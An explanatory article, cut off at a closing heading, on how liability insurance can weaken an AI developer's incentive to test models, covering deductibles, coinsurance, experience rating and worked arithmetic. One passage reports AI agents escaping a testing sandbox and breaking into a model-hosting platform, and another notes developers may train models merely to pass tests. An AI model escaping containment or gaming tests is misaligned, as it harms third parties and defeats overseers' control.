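# Insurance contracts and moral hazard when an AI developer's safety effort is hidden

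## Why insurance can weaken a developer's reason to test

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to people it has harmed. An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic might face claims from a business whose computers its AI agent broke into, or from a family that holds its chatbot responsible for a death. The developer can make such claims less likely by testing a model before release and acting on the results, but it must supply all the money and time for testing. Once it is insured, much of the money saved by preventing an accident goes to the insurer. Economists call the result *moral hazard*, meaning that an insured party has less reason to take care when someone else pays for its losses.

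An insurer often cannot see whether a developer has tested properly, so it cannot simply require the tests in the contract. It can still leave part of each loss with the developer, tie the premium to the developer's loss record, bring several developers into a pool that shares losses, or give a discount for tests that an outsider can verify. How well any of these would work for AI depends partly on loss data, which hardly exist yet.

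### The parties and the promise

The developer pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay damages that the developer legally owes to an injured third party, up to the policy limit. In some policies, the cost of defending the lawsuit comes out of the same limit, so a long lawsuit leaves less for the victim's claim. The developer is responsible for anything above the limit.

In liability insurance, the third party who is harmed has no contract with the insurer or the insured. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, a survey of the theory, count this among the features that distinguish liability insurance from, say, fire insurance. The owner of an uninsured house bears the whole cost of a fire, but an uninsured developer pays for the harm its model does to strangers only as far as tort law (the law of civil wrongs) requires. Under strict liability it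 pays whether or not it was careful, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it wasn't careful enough. So the developer may have too little reason to test even without insurance.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed escaped from a testing sandbox (a closed computing environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The law firm Stewarts used the case to examine which insurance policies would pay in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). In its analysis, the victim's own cyber policy looks fairly dependable, since typical wordings cover unauthorised access by any person or system. The developer's cover is weaker. Its cyber policy will not automatically pay for attacks that its agents launch on others, and an errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work, generally requires a wrongful act by the company itself. If no policy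 pays, the developer bears the loss and moral hazard does not arise.

### Effort that an insurer cannot see or prove

Pre-deployment testing is a *precaution*, meaning any costly step that makes a loss less likely or smaller. Some parts of testing produce records that an insurer can request, but the most important parts are harder to check.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately attack a model to learn how it fails. A developer can try a few well-known tricks in an afternoon or pay specialists to work on the model for weeks, and either way it ends up with a red-team report. *Elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, is worse for the insurer because a less thorough search is more likely to produce a clean result. Some abilities appear only when testers supply the right tools, prompts or extra training, so a team that finds nothing may have searched hard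 or barely searched.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell how a developer responds to a bad test result. The developer may remove the cause of the failure, or it may train the model until it passes that particular test. An insurer also can't easily judge the developer's willingness to delay, because it sees the release date but not the date a more cautious company would have chosen. Even the developer may run short of time. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

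*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, predicts that once a developer has cover, its evaluations will become shallower, its red-teaming will stop at obvious prompt attacks, it will patch more slowly after an incident, and it will release more autonomous models earlier. The memo also predicts that developers will shift effort towards controls that are easy to display but less relevant to the actual hazard. These predictions are plausible, but they come from insurance theory rather than the observed conduct of any laboratory, so they are not empirical findings.

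Economists call effort *hidden action* when the insurer cannot observe it, or cannot prove it in court, and so cannot write it into the contract. Proof matters as much as observation. An insurer might place an expert inside the developer's offices and learn that the red-teaming was thin, but it would then have to persuade a judge that the developer had broken a promise to test "thoroughly", a word with no agreed measure. Parra and Winter give the example of car insurance, where no policy specifies how closely the driver must watch the road.

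Insurers seem to know little about AI at the firms they cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that underwriters collected little data on their customers' use of AI. That survey concerned businesses that use AI. A frontier developer, with a few models and a specially negotiated policy, can expect closer questions, but it can also hide more from an insurer because its tests are technical and its best evidence is confidential.

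### Hidden action is different from adverse selection

Insurers also suffer similar losses from *adverse selection*, the tendency of riskier buyers, who know their risk better than the insurer does, to buy more cover. Parra and Winter distinguish it from hidden action by timing. In adverse selection, the buyer already knows something the insurer doesn't when they sign, whereas in hidden action they have the same information at signing and the buyer knows more only afterwards.

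Suppose two developers buy the same policy in January. One buys it because it knows its model has an unrepaired weakness, which is adverse selection. The other has an ordinary model and testing budget, but cuts the budget in April because the insurer will pay for accidents, which is moral hazard. By December the insurer may have paid the same claims on both, so heavy losses among insured developers would not show which problem had caused them.

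The remedies differ. Closer questioning before the sale helps an insurer sort good risks from bad ones. Without it, according to the memo on mandatory insurance, two laboratories may land in the same price band even though only one runs rigorous evaluations and staged releases, and the careful one then subsidises the careless one. But even the best questionnaire can't control what a developer does after the sale, so the insurer also needs terms that still have consequences once the contract is signed.

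### From Arrow to Shavell

Insurers spoke of moral hazard long before economists analyzed it. The term became common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as private and social insurance grew in Europe and the United States. Parra and Winter credit Kenneth Arrow's 1963 paper with the first economic analysis and name Mark Pauly's 1968 paper as another important early contribution. Since Arrow, economists have known that the basic response is to leave some of the risk with the insured party. This gives buyers less of the protection they wanted, so every contract in this literature is a compromise between protection and incentive.

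A developer that tests less once insured does so because testing now benefits it less. It may not have broken a promise or lied, so the word "moral" in "moral hazard" need not imply an accusation.

In the 1970s, the insurance problem became one case of a wider theory, in which a *principal* depends on the effort of an *agent* it cannot watch. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) was an early link between the two, and it analyzed care that the insurer observes separately from care that it does not. AI testing involves both kinds. An insurer can confirm that an outside laboratory ran a named test on a named model, and can price the policy accordingly, but it cannot confirm how hard the developer's own staff looked for trouble. For that hidden effort, the insurer can base the contract's terms only on losses.

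In the modern theory, the insurer sets a premium *r* and a payment *I(x)* for every possible loss *x*, and the insured party then chooses the level of effort that suits it best. The contract must let the insurer at least break even on average, and the insurer must base the premium on the effort the insured party will actually choose. This second condition is called the *incentive constraint*. For a developer, it means that testing must be in its own interest under the contract.

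### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer is about to release a model that, without thorough testing, has an 8% chance of causing a $100m loss to third parties. Thorough testing costs $2m and cuts the chance to 4%. The developer is legally liable for the whole loss however careful it was, and can afford to pay it. It is also *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about its average cost and would pay nothing extra for certainty.

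Without insurance, the developer expects to pay $8m in damages if it skips the test (8% of $100m) and $4m if it tests. The test costs $2m and reduces expected damages by $4m, so the developer runs it.

Now suppose an insurer covers the entire loss at a premium that does not depend on whether the developer tests. A *fair premium* equals the insurer's expected payments, with nothing added for costs or profit. If the insurer expects no testing, the fair premium is $8m.

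| | Testing | Expected damages the developer pays | Premium | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, tests | $2m | $4m | – | $6m |
| Uninsured, does not test | – | $8m | – | $8m |
| Fully insured, tests | $2m | – | $8m | $10m |
| Fully insured, does not test | – | – | $8m | $8m |

The fully insured developer pays the $8m premium whether or not it tests. Testing would add $2m to its costs and bring it nothing, so it does not test, and the public faces twice the risk of an accident.

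The insurer could charge $4m, the fair premium for a tested model, in exchange for a promise to test. If nobody can check the promise, the developer saves $2m by breaking it, and the insurer pays out $8m on average against a premium of $4m. An insurer that expects this charges $8m from the start. The developer then still skips a $2m test that would cut the expected payout by $4m. If the developer could prove that it tests, it would pay $6m in all, $4m for the premium and $2m for the test, instead of $8m. The developer bears the extra $2m, so it has its own reason to want a contract under which insurers can believe that it tests.

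The arithmetic can be put in one line. Write *c* for the cost of the test, *p₀* and *p₁* for the chance of a loss without and with it, *L* for the loss and *I* for the insurer's payment. The developer tests when

*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × (*L* − *I*).

The premium is not part of the condition for testing, because the developer owes it whether or not it tests. Without insurance, the condition is $2m < $4m, which holds. With full insurance, the right-hand side falls to zero and the condition fails. Partial cover lies between these cases, and the share of the loss that the developer must bear for the condition to hold can be calculated.

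A risk-neutral developer with no outside reason to insure would not buy this policy, since it pays $6m uninsured and $8m with full cover. The standard theory explains the purchase by assuming that the buyer dislikes risk, but companies have other reasons to insure. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot show the relevant cover, and a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, describes AI policies as a way to reassure nervous regulators and investors. Parra and Winter conjecture that corporate buyers may often be paying for the insurer's help in managing risk. If so, a good insurer could raise the level of testing, but only by increasing the part of it that the insurer can see.

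### The market at the end of 2026

Most AI losses that insurers cover today fall under ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, a situation the trade calls "silent AI". Since January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* lists three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes only injury and damage under the products part of the policy. Insurers can file an exclusion with a state regulator without using it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 across 49 states, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance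 Exposures* still describes the rollout as limited. AIG has secured the option to use the exclusions but told the press that it has no current plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

A small specialist market is growing alongside the older policies. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50m. Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, two newer firms with links to Lloyd's, sell cover for AI risks, and Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, available from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Much of this cover is for companies that use AI, and the sums are small compared with a large developer's exposure. Testudo's chief executive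 told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

Only limited information is available about the developers' own insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money as self-insurance. Anthropic's filing for its public share sale is firmer evidence. It says the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that it also discloses a $1.5bn copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover. Both companies have reportedly looked at *captives*, subsidiaries that a firm sets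 up to insure itself. A captive does little to weaken the reason to test, since the group still bears any loss that the captive doesn't pass on to reinsurers. On these figures, the largest developers would bear most of a multibillion-dollar loss themselves because no one would sell them more cover. A $100m loss like the one in the example would fall within OpenAI's reported limit, and the effect on testing would then depend on how much of that loss the policy leaves OpenAI to pay.

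## How much of each loss the developer must keep

In the worked example, full cover removed the developer's reason to run a $2m test. The insurer can restore that reason by leaving part of the loss with the developer. Under *coinsurance*, the developer pays a fixed share of every loss. Under a *deductible*, it pays the first part of a loss, up to a fixed amount. *Retention* is the general term for any part of the loss the developer keeps. More retention gives the developer a stronger reason to test, but also leaves it with more of the risk it wanted to insure against. The insurer therefore looks for the smallest retention that still leads the developer to run the test.

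### The contract problem in symbols

Parra and Winter set out the problem from the buyer's side. The insured party has wealth *w* and chooses an amount of effort *a*. It then suffers a random loss *x*, and more effort makes large losses less likely. After the premium *r* and the insurer's payment *I(x)*, it has *w* − *r* − *x* + *I(x)*. A function *u* converts this wealth into utility, a measure of how well off the insured is. For a *risk-averse* party the function flattens as wealth grows, so the second million lost hurts more than the first. The burden of effort is *v(a)*. The best policy maximises

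E[*u*(*w* − *r* − *x* + *I(x)*)] − *v(a)*

under two conditions:

- *a* is the effort that the insured would choose for itself once it holds the policy (the incentive constraint);
- *r* is at least E[*I(x)*], so that the insurer breaks even.

E is the average over all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities under effort *a*. If the insurer could observe effort and enforce a promise about it, the incentive constraint would disappear, and the best policy would be full cover at a premium based on the promised effort.

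Parra and Winter also assume that the insured buys only one policy. In practice, if a developer could insure its retained share with a second company, it would lose the incentive for safety that the first contract was meant to create. The first insurer has to forbid a second policy, or at least find out about it.

The problem is hard to solve when there are many possible levels of effort, so economists usually replace the incentive constraint with the simpler condition that a slight change in effort would bring the insured no gain. Parra and Winter do the same but acknowledge that the assumptions known to justify it are restrictive. If there are only two levels of effort, testing or not testing, simple arithmetic is enough to solve the problem.

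### The smallest share that makes testing pay

As the worked example showed, the developer tests if the cost *c* is less than the fall in the chance of a loss multiplied by the part of the loss that it bears. If it keeps a share *s* of the loss *L*, that part is *sL*. Writing Δ*p* for *p₀* − *p₁*, testing is at least as cheap as not testing when

*c* ≤ Δ*p* × *s* × *L*, or *s* ≥ *c* / (Δ*p* × *L*).

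In the example, the developer must keep at least 2 / (0.04 × 100), or 50%, of each loss. At exactly 50% it is indifferent between testing and not testing, and economists conventionally assume that it tests.

In dollars, the same condition is *sL* ≥ *c*/Δ*p*, where *c*/Δ*p* is $50m. An accident must leave the developer at least $50m worse off than no accident would, an amount called the *incentive gap*. Any loss the developer bears because of an accident counts towards it. If an accident would also cost the developer $20m in departing customers, which no policy repays, the policy needs to leave it only $30m of the damages. A premium rebate that the developer forfeits after a claim can also fill part of the gap.

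A retention just below the threshold is no better than full cover here. If the developer keeps 40% of each loss, skipping the test saves it $2m and adds only $1.6m to its expected damages, so it skips the test. The insurer foresees this and charges $4.8m for its 60% of an 8% risk. The developer also expects to pay $3.2m in damages itself, for a total of $8m, the same as with full cover. If it keeps 50%, it tests. It then pays a $2m premium and $2m for the test, and expects to pay $2m in damages. The total is $6m, the same as if the insurer could watch the test.

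The share the developer must keep rises as Δ*p* falls. If the test cut the chance of a loss by three percentage points rather than four, the developer would have to keep 67%, and a contract that left it 50% would not motivate it to run the test. If the test cut the chance by only one point, the incentive gap would be $200m, twice the loss, and even an uninsured developer would skip the test.

Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, an early mathematical model of AI liability insurance, arrive at the same condition. Their AI company sells software that diagnoses Covid-19. Its hidden effort goes into collecting training data, and more data makes wrong diagnoses rarer. The company chooses between high and low effort, while the insurer pays a share ρ of every loss. By their Proposition 1, the company chooses high effort when

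Pr(low) − Pr(high) ≥ [*c*(high) − *c*(low)] / *L̄*.

The left-hand side is the fall in the chance of a misdiagnosis, Δ*p*. The numerator is the extra cost of high effort, *c*. *L̄* is the company's share of the harm, 1 − ρ times the harm that misdiagnoses would do across all its users, so it corresponds to *sL*. The proposition then becomes Δ*p* ≥ *c*/(*sL*), which rearranges to the rule for *s* above.

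Ge and Zhu's figures show how insurance weakens a company's incentive to reduce errors. They put the cost of a false positive at $216 in lost work. Their inputs for a false negative (delayed treatment, lost work and infected colleagues) add up to $4,684. For a product with 100 users, lowering both error rates by one percentage point would save an uninsured company $4,900. If an insurer paid 80% of losses, the company would keep only $980 of that saving, so it would spend no more than $980 on the improvement. The model also includes losses from the unpredictability of AI, which the company cannot prevent. These losses raise the premium but do not appear in the incentive condition.

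Ge and Zhu look for the contract that is best for the insurer, while Parra and Winter look for the one that is best for the insured. The incentive constraint is the same in both models because it concerns only what the insured does after signing.

Ge and Zhu assume that the insurer knows how the developer's hidden effort changes the distribution of losses. This is reasonable for a diagnostic classifier, since anyone can train it on data sets of different sizes and count the errors. But an insurer can't release a frontier model twice, once with thorough red-teaming and once without, and compare the number of accidents. Its Δ*p* for such a model would be a judgment, and the share of each loss that the developer must keep would be no more reliable than that.

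### What keeping a share costs the developer

A risk-neutral developer is no worse off for bearing the risk of half a loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025), written by an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the new specialist insurers, treats firms as typically risk-neutral. But a company that loses $100m in a bad year may have to raise money on poor terms or delay research, and it may then act as if it were risk-averse.

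Ge and Zhu use a standard formula for this, *exponential utility*, in which wealth *y* gives utility 1 − e^(−ε*y*) and a larger ε means greater dislike of risk. Let ε be 0.01 per $1m, an invented figure like the others in the example. A developer with this attitude would pay $62m to escape an even chance of losing $100m, or $12m more than the average loss. When it faces a retained loss *R* with probability *p*, the certain payment that it would find equally bad is

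(1/ε) × ln(1 − *p* + *p* e^(ε*R*)).

The *cost of risk-bearing* is the amount by which this exceeds the average loss *pR*, and it grows much faster than the retention. With a 4% chance of an accident, the cost is about $20,000 when the developer keeps $10m of the loss, $560,000 when it keeps $50m, and $2.6m when it keeps the whole $100m.

The incentive constraint changes as well. The developer tests when the cost of the test plus the certain equivalent at 4% is no more than the certain equivalent at 8%. Setting the two sides equal and solving for the retained loss gives

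e^(ε*R*) = [(1 − *p₁*) e^(ε*c*) − (1 − *p₀*)] / [*p₀* − *p₁* e^(ε*c*)].

In the example, the right-hand side is about 1.515, so *R* is about $41.6m, or 42% of the loss. A risk-neutral developer would need to keep 50%. A risk-averse developer can keep less because it gives a retained loss more weight than its average amount, and so does more to avoid it.

At a fair premium, the developer's total cost is the expected damages (whoever pays them), the test and the cost of risk-bearing:

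| Arrangement | Expected damages | Test | Risk-bearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, testing that the insurer can observe | $4.0m | $2.0m | – | $6.0m |
| Developer keeps 42%, hidden testing | $4.0m | $2.0m | $0.4m | $6.4m |
| Full cover, no testing | $8.0m | – | – | $8.0m |
| No insurance, developer tests | $4.0m | $2.0m | $2.6m | $8.6m |

Because testing is hidden, the developer pays $0.4m more than it would if the insurer could observe it. A reliable way to prove that it ran the test would be worth up to that much. The bottom two rows show that this developer would rather have full cover and skip the test than go uninsured and run it. If insurers offered only full cover, it would buy the policy and stop testing, which would double the chance of an accident.

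Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Mitigating Moral Hazard in Cyber Insurance Using Risk Preference Design*, point out that hidden effort costs the insurer nothing when the insured is risk-neutral and that the cost can grow with risk aversion. The example follows this pattern. If ε doubled, keeping only 36% of the loss would be enough to make the developer test, but its total cost would rise to $6.6m because each retained dollar would burden it more. Liu and Zhu suggest that insurers could change their customers' attitudes to risk through marketing and other information campaigns. This seems less promising for a handful of AI companies with their own finance departments than for the large population of computer users in their model.

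### Some cover, but not full cover

Parra and Winter prove that some insurance is always worth having and that full insurance is never optimal when effort is hidden. The uninsured developer in the table illustrates the first result. It would pay about $100,000 to pass on $1m of its possible loss, and the insurer's expected cost for that cover is $40,000. The developer would still have $99m at stake and would still test. In the general model, where any cover may reduce effort a little, the insurer can safely sell the first dollar of insurance because it has almost nothing at risk if effort falls.

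At the other end, close to full cover, keeping a little of the loss costs the developer almost nothing and brings a real gain. Suppose a fully covered developer takes back $1m of its possible loss. Bearing that risk costs it less than $400. A precaution that costs $8,000 and makes an accident one percentage point less likely now saves the developer $10,000 in expected losses, so it takes the precaution, and the insurer's expected payments fall by almost $1m.

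The proof that full cover is never best applies only when effort can change by small amounts. If the only precaution available is one large test, a small retention won't induce the developer to run it, and a retention large enough to do so may cost too much. In the example, once the test costs more than about $3.2m, the cheapest contract is full cover with no testing. The test saves $4m in expected damages, so it is worth running at any price below that. Between those two prices, a risk-averse developer and its insurer would give up a worthwhile test because the insurer cannot see whether it was run.

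### Deductible or coinsurance

Every accident in the example costs exactly $100m, so the developer keeps the same loss under a 42% share as under a $42m deductible. The two differ when losses vary in size, and the better choice then depends on whether effort makes accidents rarer or smaller. Winter's *Moral Hazard and Insurance Contracts* organises the theory around this distinction.

If testing changes only the probability of an accident, the best policy has a deductible and pays everything above it, as Bengt Holmström showed in 1979. Parra and Winter explain that the size of the loss is then no evidence of whether the developer tested, so making the developer bear a larger amount after a larger loss would add to its risk without improving its incentive. Ideally, it would bear the same amount after every accident. But it wouldn't report an accident if that meant bearing more than the loss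 itself, so it keeps all of a small loss and a fixed amount of a large one.

A deductible can save a lot compared with coinsurance when a few accidents are much worse than the rest. Suppose the average loss is still $100m, but nine accidents in ten cost $50m and the tenth costs $550m. A deductible of $42m still makes the developer test, at a total cost of $6.4m. Coinsurance also makes the developer test if it keeps 28% of each loss, but it then bears $14m of an ordinary loss and $156m of the rare one. The risk of losing $156m provides most of the incentive, and the total cost rises to $6.9m.

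Huberman, Mayers and Smith (1983), in *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules*, give another reason for using deductibles to control moral hazard. When an insurer's administrative costs include fixed costs and economies of scale, deductibles would not be optimal without moral hazard. But the policy that would be optimal in that case itself creates moral hazard, which deductibles control.

The best policy is nearly the opposite when effort changes only the size of a loss. It pays small losses in full and leaves the insured with part of any loss above a critical value. Charging the insured for a small loss would punish it for an accident it could not have prevented, and would give it no reason to keep the loss small. Parra and Winter admit that insurers don't sell such policies, and conclude more modestly that deductibles are a poor way to discourage carelessness about the size of losses.

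Testing a model before release mostly affects the probability of an accident, while monitoring it after release and rolling it back to an earlier version when something goes wrong mostly affect the size of the loss. Suppose an AI agent does $5m of damage an hour until its developer withdraws it, and each hour offline costs the developer $2m in revenue. Under a policy with a $42m deductible and full cover above it, the developer has good reason to withdraw the agent in the early hours. Once the damage passes $42m, the insurer pays for the rest, and the developer gains $2m for every further hour it leaves the agent running. For withdrawal to be worthwhile at that stage, the developer would have to bear at least 40% of the damage above the deductible.

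Most developers need both kinds of precaution. In Holmström's analysis, when effort affects both the probability and the size of losses, the best contract may combine a deductible with coinsurance above it. With a $42m deductible and a 40% share of the rest, the developer would bear about $65m of a $100m loss and about $245m of a $550m one. A small company might be unable to pay the larger sum, which would make its incentive weaker than the contract terms imply.

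### When a larger loss is not a sign of carelessness

It seems natural that the developer's retained amount should at least never fall as the loss grows. Parra and Winter show that this holds under the *monotone likelihood ratio* condition, which requires larger losses to be stronger evidence of low effort. They also give an example in which it fails. A loss can take four sizes, and care shifts the probabilities from the first row below towards the second:

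| Size of loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| With care, probabilities move towards | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Care lowers the average loss from 2.8 towards 2.2, but losses of 2 and 4 are typical of carelessness, while losses of 1 and 3 are typical of care. The best policy therefore makes the insured pay more after a loss of 2 or 4 than after a loss of 1 or 3. Such a policy would be awkward to run, because an insured party with a loss of 2 would be better off if the loss grew to 3.

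AI losses could well break the condition. Suppose that an untested model has a 7% chance of an ordinary accident and a 1% chance of a catastrophe from a cause that nobody thought to test for. Testing lowers the chance of an ordinary accident to 3% and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The total falls from 8% to 4%, as in the worked example, but only an ordinary accident is evidence of poor testing. A catastrophe is equally likely with or without testing, so making the developer pay more after one would punish it for bad luck. If the testing were instead aimed specifically at catastrophic abilities, a catastrophe would be strong evidence of neglect, and the developer should keep more of the loss. To choose the shape of the retention, an insurer has to know which kinds of accident the tests prevent, as well as how many.

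One model can also cause several losses in a year. Arrow's 1963 analysis implied that a single deductible on the year's total losses is the best way to limit the insured's risk, but insurers seldom use this design. Cohen gives two reasons in *The Disadvantages of Aggregate Deductibles*: it leads to higher expected costs of verifying claims and to more moral hazard than a separate deductible on each loss. A developer that uses up its annual deductible in March has full cover, and no financial reason to be careful, until the policy renews. With a separate deductible, the developer has something at stake in every accident, but the policy must define what counts as one accident. If the same fault in a model harms a thousand customers, the developer could bear one deductible or up to a thousand, depending on that definition.

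### Evidence that cover reduces care

Nobody can yet measure whether insured AI developers test less, but economists have studied whether insured drivers take less care. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from the 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Car insurance was compulsory in 22 states by 1975 and in 45 by 1997.

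Dangerous roads may lead more people to buy insurance, so simply comparing states would mislead. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used the introduction of compulsory-insurance laws as an *instrument*, a source of change in insurance that should be unrelated to how people would have driven anyway. They left out states and years with no-fault rules, which limit accident victims' right to sue and so change drivers' incentives in another way. They also controlled for factors such as income, unemployment and crime, as well as lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

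In the 2003 working paper, which reports the design in detail, the laws cut the share of uninsured motorists by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. In the main estimate, each one-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%. This estimate is based on drivers who bought insurance only because the law required it. In a separate analysis, no-fault limits on liability, which also reduce what a careless driver has to pay, raised deaths by about 6%.

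These results support the theory, with some weaknesses. If the laws made newly insured drivers careless, deaths should have risen where states adopted them, but the direct estimates do not show this clearly. The basic estimate is slightly negative and the estimate within four years of a law's adoption is positive, but neither is statistically significant. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, drove more carefully and offset part of the effect. The main estimate also loses its significance in the four-year window, which has only about a third of the observations.

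*On the Road Again* bears more directly on how much a policy should leave uncovered, because it studies the amount of insurance drivers must hold. Using data on US states from 1982 to 2006, it finds higher traffic death rates where states raised the compulsory minimum. This association is consistent with Cohen and Dehejia's result, though states that raise their minimums may differ in other ways.

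The size of the effect will not carry over to AI. Insurance seems to affect how carefully people drive even though they risk being hurt themselves. A developer's managers are seldom hurt when their model harms strangers, which suggests a stronger effect for AI. But a large company may lose customers, staff and political goodwill after an accident, and those losses would keep it careful even with full cover.

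*Liability and Liability Insurance*, a study of medical malpractice, reports that physicians carried virtually complete insurance, with high limits and no deductibles or coinsurance. Insurers also adjusted premiums to a doctor's past claims less often than the statistics would have allowed. The study notes that this contradicts the predictions of Arrow and others. One possible explanation is that a malpractice suit takes up a doctor's time, causes distress and damages the doctor's reputation, and because insurance doesn't compensate for these harms, the doctor already bears enough of the loss. Another is that doctors strongly disliked retained risk and insurers competed by removing it. An AI developer with good lawyers and many insurers competing for its business might get equally generous terms, but it is in a weak position to demand them if insurance capacity is as scarce as it was at the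 end of 2026.

### Whether a deductible is only missing insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two legal scholars who doubt that insurers can act as safety regulators, object to calling deductibles a tool against moral hazard. Trout reports their view that a deductible is an absence of insurance, so the insurer deserves no credit for the care a developer takes over the uninsured part of a loss.

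The example largely supports them. The developer's retention can never exceed the loss, so a developer that can pay its debts never has a stronger reason to test under a deductible than it would without insurance. A $42m deductible only brings the chance of an accident back down to 4%, the level without insurance. If a test is too expensive for an uninsured developer to run, no deductible will lead it to run the test. If insurance is to make AI developers safer than they would be without it, it has to do so through other parts of the contract.

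Still, compared with having no insurance, the deductible lets the developer pass on $58m of a $100m loss without testing less, and it cuts the developer's total cost from $8.6m to $6.4m. The insurer can safely cover the $58m because the developer keeps the other $42m, which gives it a reason to keep testing.

Trout concedes that Abraham and Schwarcz have a point but argues that their description is misleading, because people do not adjust their precautions in proportion to their cover, and even a small deductible can have a large effect if it pushes the insured across a threshold. His main evidence is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which studied how patients' use of medical care changes with what they must pay for it. That decision is quite different from a company's choice of how hard to test a product, so the experiment offers little guidance on how large an AI developer's deductible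 should be.

The incentive gap gives a better idea of the size. Each precaution's gap is its cost divided by how much it lowers the chance of a loss. If running a standard set of known attacks costs $100,000 and makes an accident one percentage point less likely, the gap is $10m, so Trout is right that a fairly small deductible is enough for this precaution. The thorough test in the example costs $2m and makes an accident four points less likely, so its gap is $50m if the developer is risk-neutral and about $42m if it is as risk-averse as assumed here. With a $10m deductible, the developer would run the standard attacks and skip the thorough test.

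## Premiums that rise or fall with the developer's loss record

Under a deductible, the developer pays when a claim arises. An insurer can impose the same cost through the premium by charging a developer more if it has had a loss. Car insurers do this when they raise a driver's premium after an accident. Trout lists this practice, *experience rating*, among the tools insurers use against moral hazard.

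*Premium-sharing rules* return part of a premium, or collect more, once results are known, and they differ in when the insurer collects the money. With a *no-claims rebate*, the developer pays a large premium at the start of the year and gets part of it back at the end if it has made no claim. With a *surcharge at renewal*, it pays an ordinary premium now, and a claim this year raises the price of next year's policy. Under *retrospective rating*, the insurer charges a provisional premium, recalculates it after the policy period from that period's losses, and then sends a refund or a further bill. A developer can avoid a surcharge by not renewing, but it would still owe a retrospective premium, because that premium is for cover it has already had.

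### A deductible under another name

In the worked example, a risk-neutral developer needs an incentive gap of $50m before it will test, and a $50m deductible at a $2m premium provides it. Suppose the insurer instead sells full cover for $52m and returns $50m if the year passes without a claim. The developer ends up in exactly the same position. It has paid $2m after a clean year and $52m after an accident, whichever policy it holds. The other premium-sharing rules can produce the same totals, if interest is ignored and the developer always pays what it owes:

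| Arrangement | Paid at the start | Later, if no accident | Later, after a $100m accident | Total without / with accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m deductible | $2m | – | Pays $50m of the damages | $2m / $52m |
| No-claims rebate | $52m | Gets $50m back | Gets nothing back | $2m / $52m |
| Retrospective rating | $2m | – | Pays $50m in further premium | $2m / $52m |
| Surcharge at renewal | $2m | – | Pays $50m extra for next year's policy | $2m / $52m |

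The insurer also breaks even on the rebate policy. If the developer tests, the insurer keeps an average of $4m ($52m less 96% of $50m) and pays out an average of $4m (4% of $100m).

A rebate also works like a deductible for small losses. If an accident costs $10m and claiming for it would forfeit a $50m rebate, the developer pays the $10m itself, as it would under a $50m deductible. As with a deductible, a rebate larger than the loss would only lead the developer to hide the loss rather than claim for it.

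A customer or regulator who reads "full cover" on such a policy could easily miss that the developer still bears $50m of a large loss. Abraham and Schwarcz's objection to deductibles therefore applies equally to this rebate.

### Cash, timing and the insurer's own failure

The rebate policy requires the developer to hand over an extra $50m for a year. If it could earn 5% on that money, it gives up $2.5m, more than the cost of the test. The insurer can solve this by adding interest to the rebate, but a young company short of cash may still be unable to pay $52m upfront.

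The developer also loses its $50m if the insurer fails during the year, even if there has been no accident. A 1% chance of failure costs the developer $500,000 on average, a risk it wouldn't run under the deductible. But the rebate protects the insurer if the developer fails, because the insurer already holds the money. A retrospective bill or a surcharge comes due just after a $100m accident, when the developer may be least able to pay.

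Companies may also give less weight to a bill they might never receive. US nuclear operators have had to cover one another's losses from major accidents since Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act in 1975, but they pay premiums for this coverage only after an accident. Trout notes that they formed no mutual insurer or effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident, when they also began to pay premiums in advance for other coverage. The accident and the new premiums came too close together to tell how much each contributed to these changes.

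### Why repetition alone adds no incentive

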